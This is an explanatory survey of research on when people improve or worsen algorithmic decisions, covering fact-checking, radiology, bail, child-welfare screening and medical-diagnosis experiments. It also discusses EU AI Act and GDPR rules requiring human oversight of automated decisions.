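All of this assumes that the human's accuracy depends only on the probability they learn, not on how it is worded or the mixture of cases behind it. People who see "70%" must be equally accurate whether every case in the group has a forecast of 70%, or half have 50% and half have 90%.

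The assumption holds for a rational person whose information is independent of the algorithm's, given the true answer. It can also hold for people who adjust their effort to the forecast, or who follow Grether's rule with the wrong weights. It usually fails when the human and the algorithm share evidence. In the extreme case, both have exactly the same information, and the human sees a forecast of 50%. If that information really does imply a 50% chance, the human can only guess. If the 50% comes from merging cases the algorithm puts at 100% with cases it puts at 0%, the human already knows every answer.

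### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues estimated V in July 2024 with 1,501 American adults, who made 45,030 judgements about whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. Participants saw a calibrated forecast from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, and could search the web themselves. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they reported.

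On average, the participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% that GPT-4o would have achieved alone. But the results differed greatly between cases.

| Forecast that the statement is true | Accuracy of humans who see it, V(x) | Accuracy of automation |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 65% | 67% | 65% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

Humans did worse than automation when the forecast was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that V is convex (p = 0.96). The best policy was therefore to automate cases with forecasts below 33% or above 69% and to show people the full forecast in the rest.

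### Testing the predictions

*A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) reports a second round that tested this policy and four others on 2,000 new participants. The researchers publicly registered all five policies before the round began. Each participant judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Accuracy predicted from the first round | Accuracy in the second round |
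|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, humans see the forecast | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, humans don't see the forecast | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Humans decide everything and see the forecast | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Humans decide everything and see one of three risk levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Humans decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Full automation | – | 73.3% |

Selective automation beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, and it beat requiring a human to decide every case with AI help by 2.6. Both differences are much too large to be due to chance. People therefore contributed something GPT-4o lacked, but only when the principal kept them away from the cases where its forecast was strong. When they decided every case, they did about as well as full automation in the first round and a percentage point worse in the second.

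Showing people the forecast in the delegated cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Those forecasts are fairly close to 50%, so they give little information about the right answer. When people had to decide every case, seeing the forecast raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Almost all the benefit of the AI came from forecasts far from 50%, which a principal can use without involving a human.

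If she doesn't show people the forecast, she should automate slightly more cases. The best policy without a displayed forecast delegates only the cases with forecasts between about 40% and 67%, and tells people that 57% of the statements they receive are true.

### Where the key assumption fails

The first-round curve underestimated how well people would do without AI. These people knew only that about 65% of the statements were true, so the method predicted that they would do as well as people who see a forecast of 65%. They did 1.6 points better, probably because statements with a forecast of exactly 65% are harder than average. The full set includes many statements about which GPT-4o was nearly certain, and these seem to be easier for people too.

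As a result, the method overestimated how much a required human gains from seeing the forecast, predicting 6.2 points when the true gain was 3.5. Part of the gap arose instead because people who saw the forecast in every case were right 73.5% of the time in the first round but 72.3% in the second, although the policy was the same. They judged more statements in the second round and worked faster, which may explain the drop.

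Despite these errors, showing the forecast still ranked above hiding it, and selective automation still ranked above the alternatives. Human and AI assessments were only weakly correlated in this task (0.13 among true statements and 0.20 among false ones). The method would be riskier for a doctor and an AI that read the same scan, because their assessments would probably be more correlated.

Agarwal and colleagues' predictions were still better than those of the fixed-expert assumption, which reuses the answers of people working without AI. Under the policy with three risk levels, people learned whether a statement came from a group in which 24%, 57% or 81% of statements were true. The fixed-expert assumption would have predicted an accuracy of 61% in the lowest group and 74% in the highest. Agarwal and colleagues predicted 73% and 79%, and the actual figures were 73% and 78%. Sorting cases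 into groups gives the human information that the fixed-expert assumption ignores.

### Overconfidence and distrust of the AI

The participants could have lost accuracy by trusting themselves too much or by trusting the AI too little, and we can't tell which from their final choices alone. But the experiment also recorded the probabilities they gave with and without AI. The answers without AI show how informative people's own evidence was. Agarwal and colleagues used this information to work out what a rational person would have concluded from that evidence and the AI's forecast together.

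| Correction | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI only | 0.1 |
| Overconfidence only | 1.7 |
| Both (fully rational use of the evidence) | 2.2 |

Overconfidence was therefore the main problem. When people in the first round said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Under Grether's rule, the correct weight on each source of information is 1, but they gave their own information a weight of 1.6 and the AI's a weight of 0.8.

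An earlier study found nearly the opposite for radiologists, who put a weight of 0.87 on their own information and 0.26 on the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to it. If so, training the fact-checkers to trust the AI would help very little, but the same training might help radiologists. However, the comparison involves different tasks and different AIs, and the researchers hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance. The comparison also assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

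A principal might try to correct people's reactions by exaggerating the forecasts. For example, she could report 100% whenever the true forecast is at least 75%. If people kept reacting to the numbers as they did in the experiment, the best exaggeration would raise accuracy from 73.5% to 74.7% when a human is required to make the decision. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration hides the difference between a forecast of 75% and one of 95%.

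She could also collect people's probabilities and let software combine them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best such combination would be right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from selective automation, and it would require a person to study every statement.

### What happened to effort

People worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement with a forecast of 100% than on one with a forecast of 50%. On average, seeing the forecast cut the time per statement from 48 seconds to 45. It also cut the share of statements for which people consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%.

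Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this crowd-out lowered the accuracy of people's own information by only about 0.1 points overall. The loss was 2.7 points for statements with a forecast below 25%, but the best policy automates those anyway. Dell'Acqua's theory, in which recruiters stop paying attention, implies a non-convex curve, but there was no sign of one here.

Selective automation also saves a lot of human time. Counting automated statements as taking no time, the average per statement fell from 45 seconds to 20 when people saw the forecast in delegated cases, and to 16 when they didn't. Not showing the forecast is attractive in practice because it is about as accurate and takes the least time.

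### When a cruder prediction works better

In a different setting, Dreyfuss and Hoong found that people who must make the decision themselves can do better with less information. They asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny real past loan applications. The AI had all the information the specialists saw, and given its score, the specialists' own judgement added nothing. When they overruled a correct reading of the score, their decisions were worse on average.

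The proposed remedy, *calibrated coarsening*, replaces the AI's score with a yes-or-no message. Suppose a specialist has doubts about some applicants and will approve them only if the AI's estimate of their chance of repayment is at least 70%. Half of them have a score of 60% and half 90%. Approving someone who defaults is as bad as denying someone who would repay, so the specialist should approve them all, but a specialist who sees the scores denies those at 60%. If the specialist sees only that an applicant's score is above 50%, and knows that such applicants repay 75% of the time, the specialist approves them all.

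Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that for a person who misjudges the evidence, some yes-or-no message would always beat the full score if the designer knew the person's own assessment of each case. If the designer doesn't know it, the best threshold for such a message is approximately the one the AI would use if it decided alone, provided that small changes in the threshold don't much affect who follows the message and that those who follow it are fairly typical. In the experiment, specialists earned 10 cents for each correct decision of either kind, so that threshold was 50%.

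| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 67% |
| AI alone | 82% |

Specialists were four points more accurate with the message at 50% than with the full score, and took about 7% less time. The messages at the other two thresholds were no better than the full score, so simplifying the display isn't enough by itself. Coarsening the score is useful when a rule requires a human, but in this experiment automation would have been eight points more accurate than specialists with the best message.

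The fact-checkers did about equally well with the full forecast and with three risk levels. The two experiments probably differ because the fact-checkers had useful information of their own, so some of their disagreements with the AI were worth keeping, unlike the loan specialists'. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that if the principal's only goal were to make people agree with the AI, the best display would be a yes-or-no message with a threshold of about 52%, close to Dreyfuss and Hoong's.

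A single threshold may not suit everyone. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that setting a threshold for each specialist based on their past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a trial with 200 to 300 loan officers to test this. Among the fact-checkers, by contrast, separate policies for more and less careful participants would have brought almost no improvement.

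### Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model

Once a principal has estimated V, she needs only a new algorithm's forecasts to predict how it would perform with the same people. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| Model | Full automation | Humans decide everything and see the forecast | Best mix | Share of cases delegated in the best mix |
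|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no web search | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The figures that involve humans are predictions from the 2024 curve, because nobody has tested GPT-5.6 Sol with participants in this experiment. If the predictions are right, replacing GPT-4o with the better model raises accuracy from 74.1% to 83.0% when a human must make every decision. But that is 3.4 points lower than automating every decision, whereas with GPT-4o, requiring a human gave slightly higher accuracy than automation.

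The best mix of human and automated decisions still sends about one statement in seven to people, but this raises accuracy by less than half a percentage point over full automation. Most of these statements have forecasts near 33% or 69%, where humans and automation do about equally well. An organisation that had to pay its fact-checkers might reasonably automate everything.

The calculation may even overstate how much humans would contribute. It assumes that they would add as much information to GPT-5.6 Sol's as they added to GPT-4o's. But the participants got much of their information from Google and Wikipedia, and a model with web search can access the same pages. The statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol still has low confidence may also be unusually hard for people, or have no clear answer. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of its apparent errors, the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous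 in 12.

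## What trials and field records show about human overrides

People who see an AI's output usually make better decisions than people who don't, but on average they do worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found this in 370 comparisons from more than 100 experiments, mostly with traditional prediction algorithms. Humans with AI scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two, which is about the 41st percentile of the better one's results if scores follow a bell curve.

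Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This pattern would arise if people gave every AI a moderate amount of trust, which is about right for an AI that is weaker than they are and too little for one that is stronger.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the experiments. Almost all the evidence came from different studies, but they found the same pattern.

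| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| Humans with AI, compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Humans with AI, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured how the AI did alone. The other comparisons, more than nine in ten of the total, don't show whether the human made the AI's decisions worse. Results also differed far more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

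Averages like these don't show why people fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. Explaining that requires experiments that record both what people believed and what they decided.

### Radiologists who read the same X-ray as the AI

Two of the economists who ran the fact-checking experiment also worked on a larger study of doctors. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Some radiologists assessed the same patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings.

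Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients who already look ill. The researchers therefore used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. The AI's advice helped when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and hurt when its predictions were uncertain.

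The researchers tested several explanations. In the one that fit best, the radiologists trusted the AI too little and also showed correlation neglect, meaning they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same X-ray.

Correlation neglect explains the harm, because it can push an estimate too far or even in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, a radiologist thinks a certain patient has a 70% chance of it, and the AI's forecast is 30%. A radiologist who treats that forecast as independent of their own judgment will become more confident, because 30% is above the 20% base rate. But if the AI's forecast is usually 60% for X-rays that look this bad to a radiologist, a forecast of 30% should make the radiologist less confident.

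Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by what would happen to a radiologist who ignored the overlap. They measured error as the gap between the reported probability and the panel's answer, which they coded as 0 or 1.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate in the right direction, and not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
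| Moves it in the right direction, but too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves it in the wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 |

Weighted by how often they occur, these changes almost exactly cancel, which is why the average effect was close to zero.

Lack of effort is a poor explanation for these results. Radiologists took 4% longer with the AI, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Different goals don't explain the results either, because the mistakes already appeared in the probabilities the radiologists reported, before any decision about treatment.

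The researchers then worked out who should decide each case. The AI alone did better than radiologists who could see its forecast when it was confident that a condition was absent, but when it was unsure, radiologists did better without the forecast. The best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Even if missing a diagnosis was treated as extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only 51% of cases, and in most of those they didn't see the AI's forecast. The version with the fewest harmful errors also saved about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per patient.

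In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, showing people the AI's forecast in delegated cases did no harm, probably because their evidence overlapped much less with the AI's. The radiology result also depends on how these radiologists used the AI. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more of them would have worked with the AI under the best policy. The AI dates from 2019, and a stronger one would presumably take over more cases.

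### Judges who override a risk score

Courts are harder to study than hospitals because a judge's decision affects which outcomes we can observe. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, we never learn whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

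Some judges might override the algorithm only because they prefer to release fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge who released 80% of defendants was compared with a rule that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If the judge is stricter than the algorithm's designers but ranks defendants the same way as the algorithm, misconduct will be the same under both.

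That rule would release some people whom the judge detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. The court assigned judges to cases by shift, which was close to random, so different judges saw similar defendants. In an invented example, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 17% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 18.5%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 20% for the whole group, including those in jail. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers usually didn't have to extend the trend far. Without this method, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

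The estimates show that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the court had followed the algorithm at the same release rates.

Letting only the best 10% of judges override would be hard, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges much more reliably than they could identify them. The better and worse judges had similar demographics and experience, although the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones reported giving more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing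 a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. That looks like an error of judgement, since one defendant's arrest is almost no evidence of the next one's risk.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk assessment but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways "suggestive of alternative objectives". The assessment did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. In simulations, following it strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young people.

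Young people are more likely to reoffend, which raises their risk scores, but a judge may also think they deserve more leniency. A judge who departs from the score for that reason hasn't necessarily misjudged the risk. Sentencing judges may pursue several goals, whereas the law allowed the bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. We can therefore be more confident that an override in the bail study was a mistake.

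### Screeners who caught a faulty score

The best field evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County. After the county introduced its screening tool, a software fault miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so call screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

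The screeners caught many of the errors. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The outcomes suggest that they were right to do so, since investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

They did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports the tool flagged as high-risk, and 57% of those it had flagged by mistake. But most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, so many of these reports may have been risky anyway.

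The screeners had advantages that other people in the loop may lack. They heard the original call, and they could look up the family's records in the county's database, where the information was correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people hired later might not do as well.

The screeners in this study did better than a broken algorithm, measured against the score that a working one would have given. That is a good reason to keep a person who can notice faults, but it doesn't show that the person improves on a working algorithm. In the bail study, the judges mostly made a working algorithm's decisions worse. An organisation has to weigh the benefit of catching faults, which may be rare, against the harm from everyday overrides.

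### Cases that an algorithm can't tell apart

Even an algorithm that works as intended treats some different cases alike. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that no available algorithm can tell apart, then check whether an expert's judgement predicts the outcome within each group. If it does, the expert is using information that the algorithms aren't.

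They tried this with eight leading algorithms and 500 chest X-rays. All eight algorithms diagnosed atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 148 of the patients. The three radiologists in the comparison each recognised that some of these patients didn't have it. The counts below follow from the rates the paper reports.

| | Patients with atelectasis diagnosed correctly (of 106) | Patients without it cleared correctly (of 42) | Correct in total (of 148) |
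|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on this group. They measure performance by the correlation between diagnosis and truth, which is zero for anyone who gives every patient the same answer. In plain accuracy, two of the radiologists each got one more patient right, and the third got nine more wrong.

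The radiologists could, however, tell some of these patients apart. Of those whom Radiologist 1 cleared, 49% had atelectasis, compared with 79% of the rest. But unless a false alarm is at least roughly as bad as a miss, a hospital should still treat someone with a 49% chance of illness, so it should follow the algorithms for this whole group.

These radiologists saw only the X-ray, and a doctor who also examined the patient might add more. The study's other experiment shows that people can add information even when they are less accurate than an algorithm overall. People looked at photographs of teams and guessed whether each team had made it out of an escape room. The best-performing group was right 67% of the time and the algorithm 72%, but among photographs that the algorithm scored alike, people's guesses still helped predict which teams had escaped.

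### Doctors using language models

Language models can now do better than doctors on many written cases. A trial published in 2024 gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose, with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model made little difference to the physicians' scores, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

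Later trials have found larger benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), 70 clinicians worked with a system that made its own diagnosis and then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. Their scores rose substantially, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they did. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease on their own. The physicians then saw a language model's answer, with links to its sources, and could change theirs.

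| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians (2024) | 74% | 76% | 16 points above doctors without AI |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if second | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | About 87% |

The last figure is a new calculation from the trial's published counts. In *From Tool to Teammate*, the difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

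Chanda and colleagues emphasise a danger in showing sources. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought the sources didn't support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought the sources did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the sources at random, but a wrong answer with a plausible citation does seem persuasive.

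The physicians did worse than the AI mostly because they rejected 61 correct answers from it that would have fixed their own errors. They only partly made up for this by keeping 31 correct answers of their own when the AI was wrong. Accepting a wrong answer from the AI didn't put them further behind it, because that only repeated its mistake. Overall, they corrected 110 of their mistakes with the AI's help and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

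All three trials used written questions or cases, which favours the AI because it could read everything the doctor could. In a clinic, a doctor can also examine the patient and ask questions, and may know things nobody has written down. But the skin-disease trial used Llama-4 Scout, which was far from the strongest model available. With GPT-5, the same system answered 93% of a larger set of similar questions correctly.

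Doctors' opinions can still be useful when an AI is more accurate than they are. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only humans or only AIs, because humans and AI make different mistakes. Nobody in these combined groups has the final say. As with the radiologists, the problem may be less what doctors know than asking them to combine it with the AI's answer in their heads.

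### Different goals or mistaken beliefs

An organisation usually cannot tell from its records of overrides whether people wanted something different or misjudged the evidence. Suppose one social worker estimates the probability of danger correctly in every case but investigates only when it is above 70%. Another investigates when their estimate is above 50%, but always puts the odds of danger at three-sevenths of their true value. When the true probability is 60%, the first doesn't investigate because 60% is below 70%. The second thinks the probability is 39% and doesn't investigate either. They make the same decision in every possible case, so no number of recorded decisions can distinguish them.

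Knowing how each case turned out would show that both of them fail to investigate cases with a 60% chance of danger, but not why.

A principal who only wants to choose which cases to automate can usually ignore whether people override the algorithm because they misjudge the risk or because they have a different goal. The distinction matters if she wants to change how people behave. Accurate feedback might correct a social worker who underestimates danger, but it wouldn't change the decisions of one who already knows the odds. The distinction also matters if the human's goal might be a good one, as with the sentencing judges who may have wanted to be lenient to young defendants.

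In Allegheny, the algorithm predicts only some of what the county cares about. A screener may also consider how recently someone investigated the family, or whether the call describes an immediate danger. An override could therefore be right even if the score is accurate and the screener and the county want the same thing.

Experiments can separate these explanations by asking people for a probability as well as a decision. The radiologists gave both, so Agarwal and colleagues could estimate beliefs and cutoffs separately. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies a cutoff of one-third. Researchers can also set the goal themselves by paying people for correct answers, as in the fact-checking experiment. But a bonus of a few cents won't replace the goals that a judge or social worker brings to a real case.

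Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate removes the effect of a judge being equally strict or lenient with everybody, but not of a judge being lenient with some people and strict with others. Such a judge will release defendants in a different order from the algorithm and so look like a bad predictor. Angelova and colleagues repeated their analysis by defendants' age, race, education level and type of charge and found similar results. This makes it less likely that such preferences explain the judges' performance, though it can't rule out preferences about characteristics missing from the data.

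A stronger field study would randomly assign which cases come with a prediction. It would record the decision-maker's own probability estimate before and after they see the prediction, and then their decision. It would also need outcomes that don't depend on the decision, which is the hardest part. A hospital can ask a panel of specialists to review every scan, but a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A court could still ask judges to record their own risk estimate whenever they override the algorithm. If a judge detains someone they rated less likely to commit misconduct than people they released, risk alone can't explain the decision.

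## Rules that require a human to decide

Even when a principal has measured where her staff help and where they do harm, the law may limit how far she can automate. In the European Union, the AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made without a human.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

High-risk systems include many of those used in credit scoring, education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Act divides the work of oversight between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, who use it. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

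- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output
- stop the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

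None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

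### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. As the law firm TLT summarises it, the article prohibits wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law allows it.

The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use in lending decisions, argued that it made no automated decisions because the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that banks refused applicants with an insufficient score "in almost all cases". The court also treated Article 22 as a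 prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains.

This test can conflict with the benchmark. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an ideal human who is right 80% of the time follows a 90% accurate algorithm in every case. Under SCHUFA, that human might not count as having made the decisions. A bank that wants its loan officers to count as decision-makers would then have a reason to welcome more overrides, including bad ones.

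The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appears to drop them, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after the AI Act changes took effect in July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

### Does a human have to decide every case?

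Xu interprets Article 14 of the 2021 proposal as a rule that the principal must always delegate. Such a rule would require a human to decide, which can lower accuracy. But the final text doesn't seem to go that far.

The best evidence that Article 14 does not require a human to decide every case is a special rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Deployers may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there are exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers would hardly have needed this rule if a human already had to decide every case. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise it. A bank could therefore argue that it may automate the clear cases and give the rest to its staff, with someone monitoring the automated decisions and able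 to reverse them.

The argument against this is that an overseer must be able to override the system "in any particular situation", and they can't override decisions they never see. Courts haven't had to choose between these readings, because the duty doesn't apply until December 2027.

Article 22 of the GDPR limits selective automation more tightly than Article 14 does. Even if Article 14 lets the bank automate its clear cases, the bank still needs one of the three GDPR exceptions for each of them.

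### False assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do the overseeing that these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies then make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because the human looks like a safeguard.

The earlier example about checking shows how this can happen. A human who checked every case would raise accuracy from 85% to 94%, and a regulator might approve the system on that basis. But the human in the example doesn't check at all when the algorithm is that good, so the public gets decisions that are 85% accurate. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

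The AI Act warns about over-reliance, but the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find several problems with how it does so. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and it doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting an algorithm that is more accurate than a human. Providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to doubt the output, and the resulting errors would harm deployers and the people whose cases they decide. This is a serious concern because the bail judges and the physicians in the skin-disease trial already rejected too much good advice.

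The Act also explicitly requires only providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, although deployers control some of its causes, including workload, training and accountability. An on-screen warning won't make a loan officer with too many files check them more carefully. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, and that "effective" oversight should mean measures that reduce the bias, since a provider could otherwise just issue a notice.

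Proving a violation would be hard. One wrong decision doesn't show that someone relied too much on the algorithm, and re-running the process as an experiment is expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention. But quick approvals are weak evidence, because spending only ten seconds on a very strong forecast may be a good use of time.

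### Reasons for a human other than accuracy

Most of the evidence against human overrides comes from algorithms that were working normally on familiar cases. A human may be worth keeping in case conditions change or something breaks. The Allegheny screeners, for example, were worth having when their tool displayed faulty scores.

The required human who lowers accuracy from 85% to 82.5% may still be worth keeping if the algorithm sometimes breaks down. Suppose the algorithm is right only half the time on days when it is broken, and the human notices and relies on their own information, which is right 80% of the time. The human then adds 30 percentage points on those days and subtracts 2.5 on the others, so keeping them raises average accuracy if the algorithm is broken for more than about 28 days a year. If mistakes during a breakdown do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about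 three days.

But a person can notice a breakdown without deciding every case. Someone who checked 20 automated decisions, and could find out the right answers, would expect about three errors if the algorithm was working and ten if it was broken, and could then stop the broken one. Sampling works less well for rare, severe errors, because 20 cases probably won't include one. If the principal can identify the kinds of cases where such errors might occur, she needs people to decide those cases.

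People may also want to contest a decision. According to Verfassungsblog, anyone subject to an automated decision under Article 22 is entitled to meaningful information about its logic. A refused borrower may also want to explain their case to someone who can change the outcome. That is a good reason to have a human available to those who object, but it doesn't require a human to review every case beforehand.

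Responsibility is a weaker reason to have a human decide every case. Somebody should answer for a harmful decision, but it could be the manager who chose the algorithm and set its cutoff. Blaming the person who handled the case can make decisions worse, as it did for the judge who was afraid to overrule a recommendation.

The strongest reply is that some decisions have no right answer to compare them with. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider treats it as unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, but an overseer might still reasonably judge the process fair, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. In court proceedings, there is no independent way to establish the correct outcome. An algorithm can predict missed court dates better than a judge, but that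 doesn't show that it would choose fairer sentences.

### How human discretion can protect a rule from gaming

People who know a fixed rule can also exploit it. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) models a principal who depends on an informed party's claims but can't verify them. She chooses what share of cases to decide by a published rule, such as an algorithm, and leaves the rest to a human who shares her goals. She judges each system by the worst equilibrium (stable pattern of behaviour) it allows.

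In one example, an auditor gives each bank a score from 0 to 1. The auditor's payoff is the score if the bank has high standards and 1 minus the score if it doesn't. Every bank wants a high score, so if one report were more attractive than the other, every bank would make it. The rule must therefore make both reports equally attractive.

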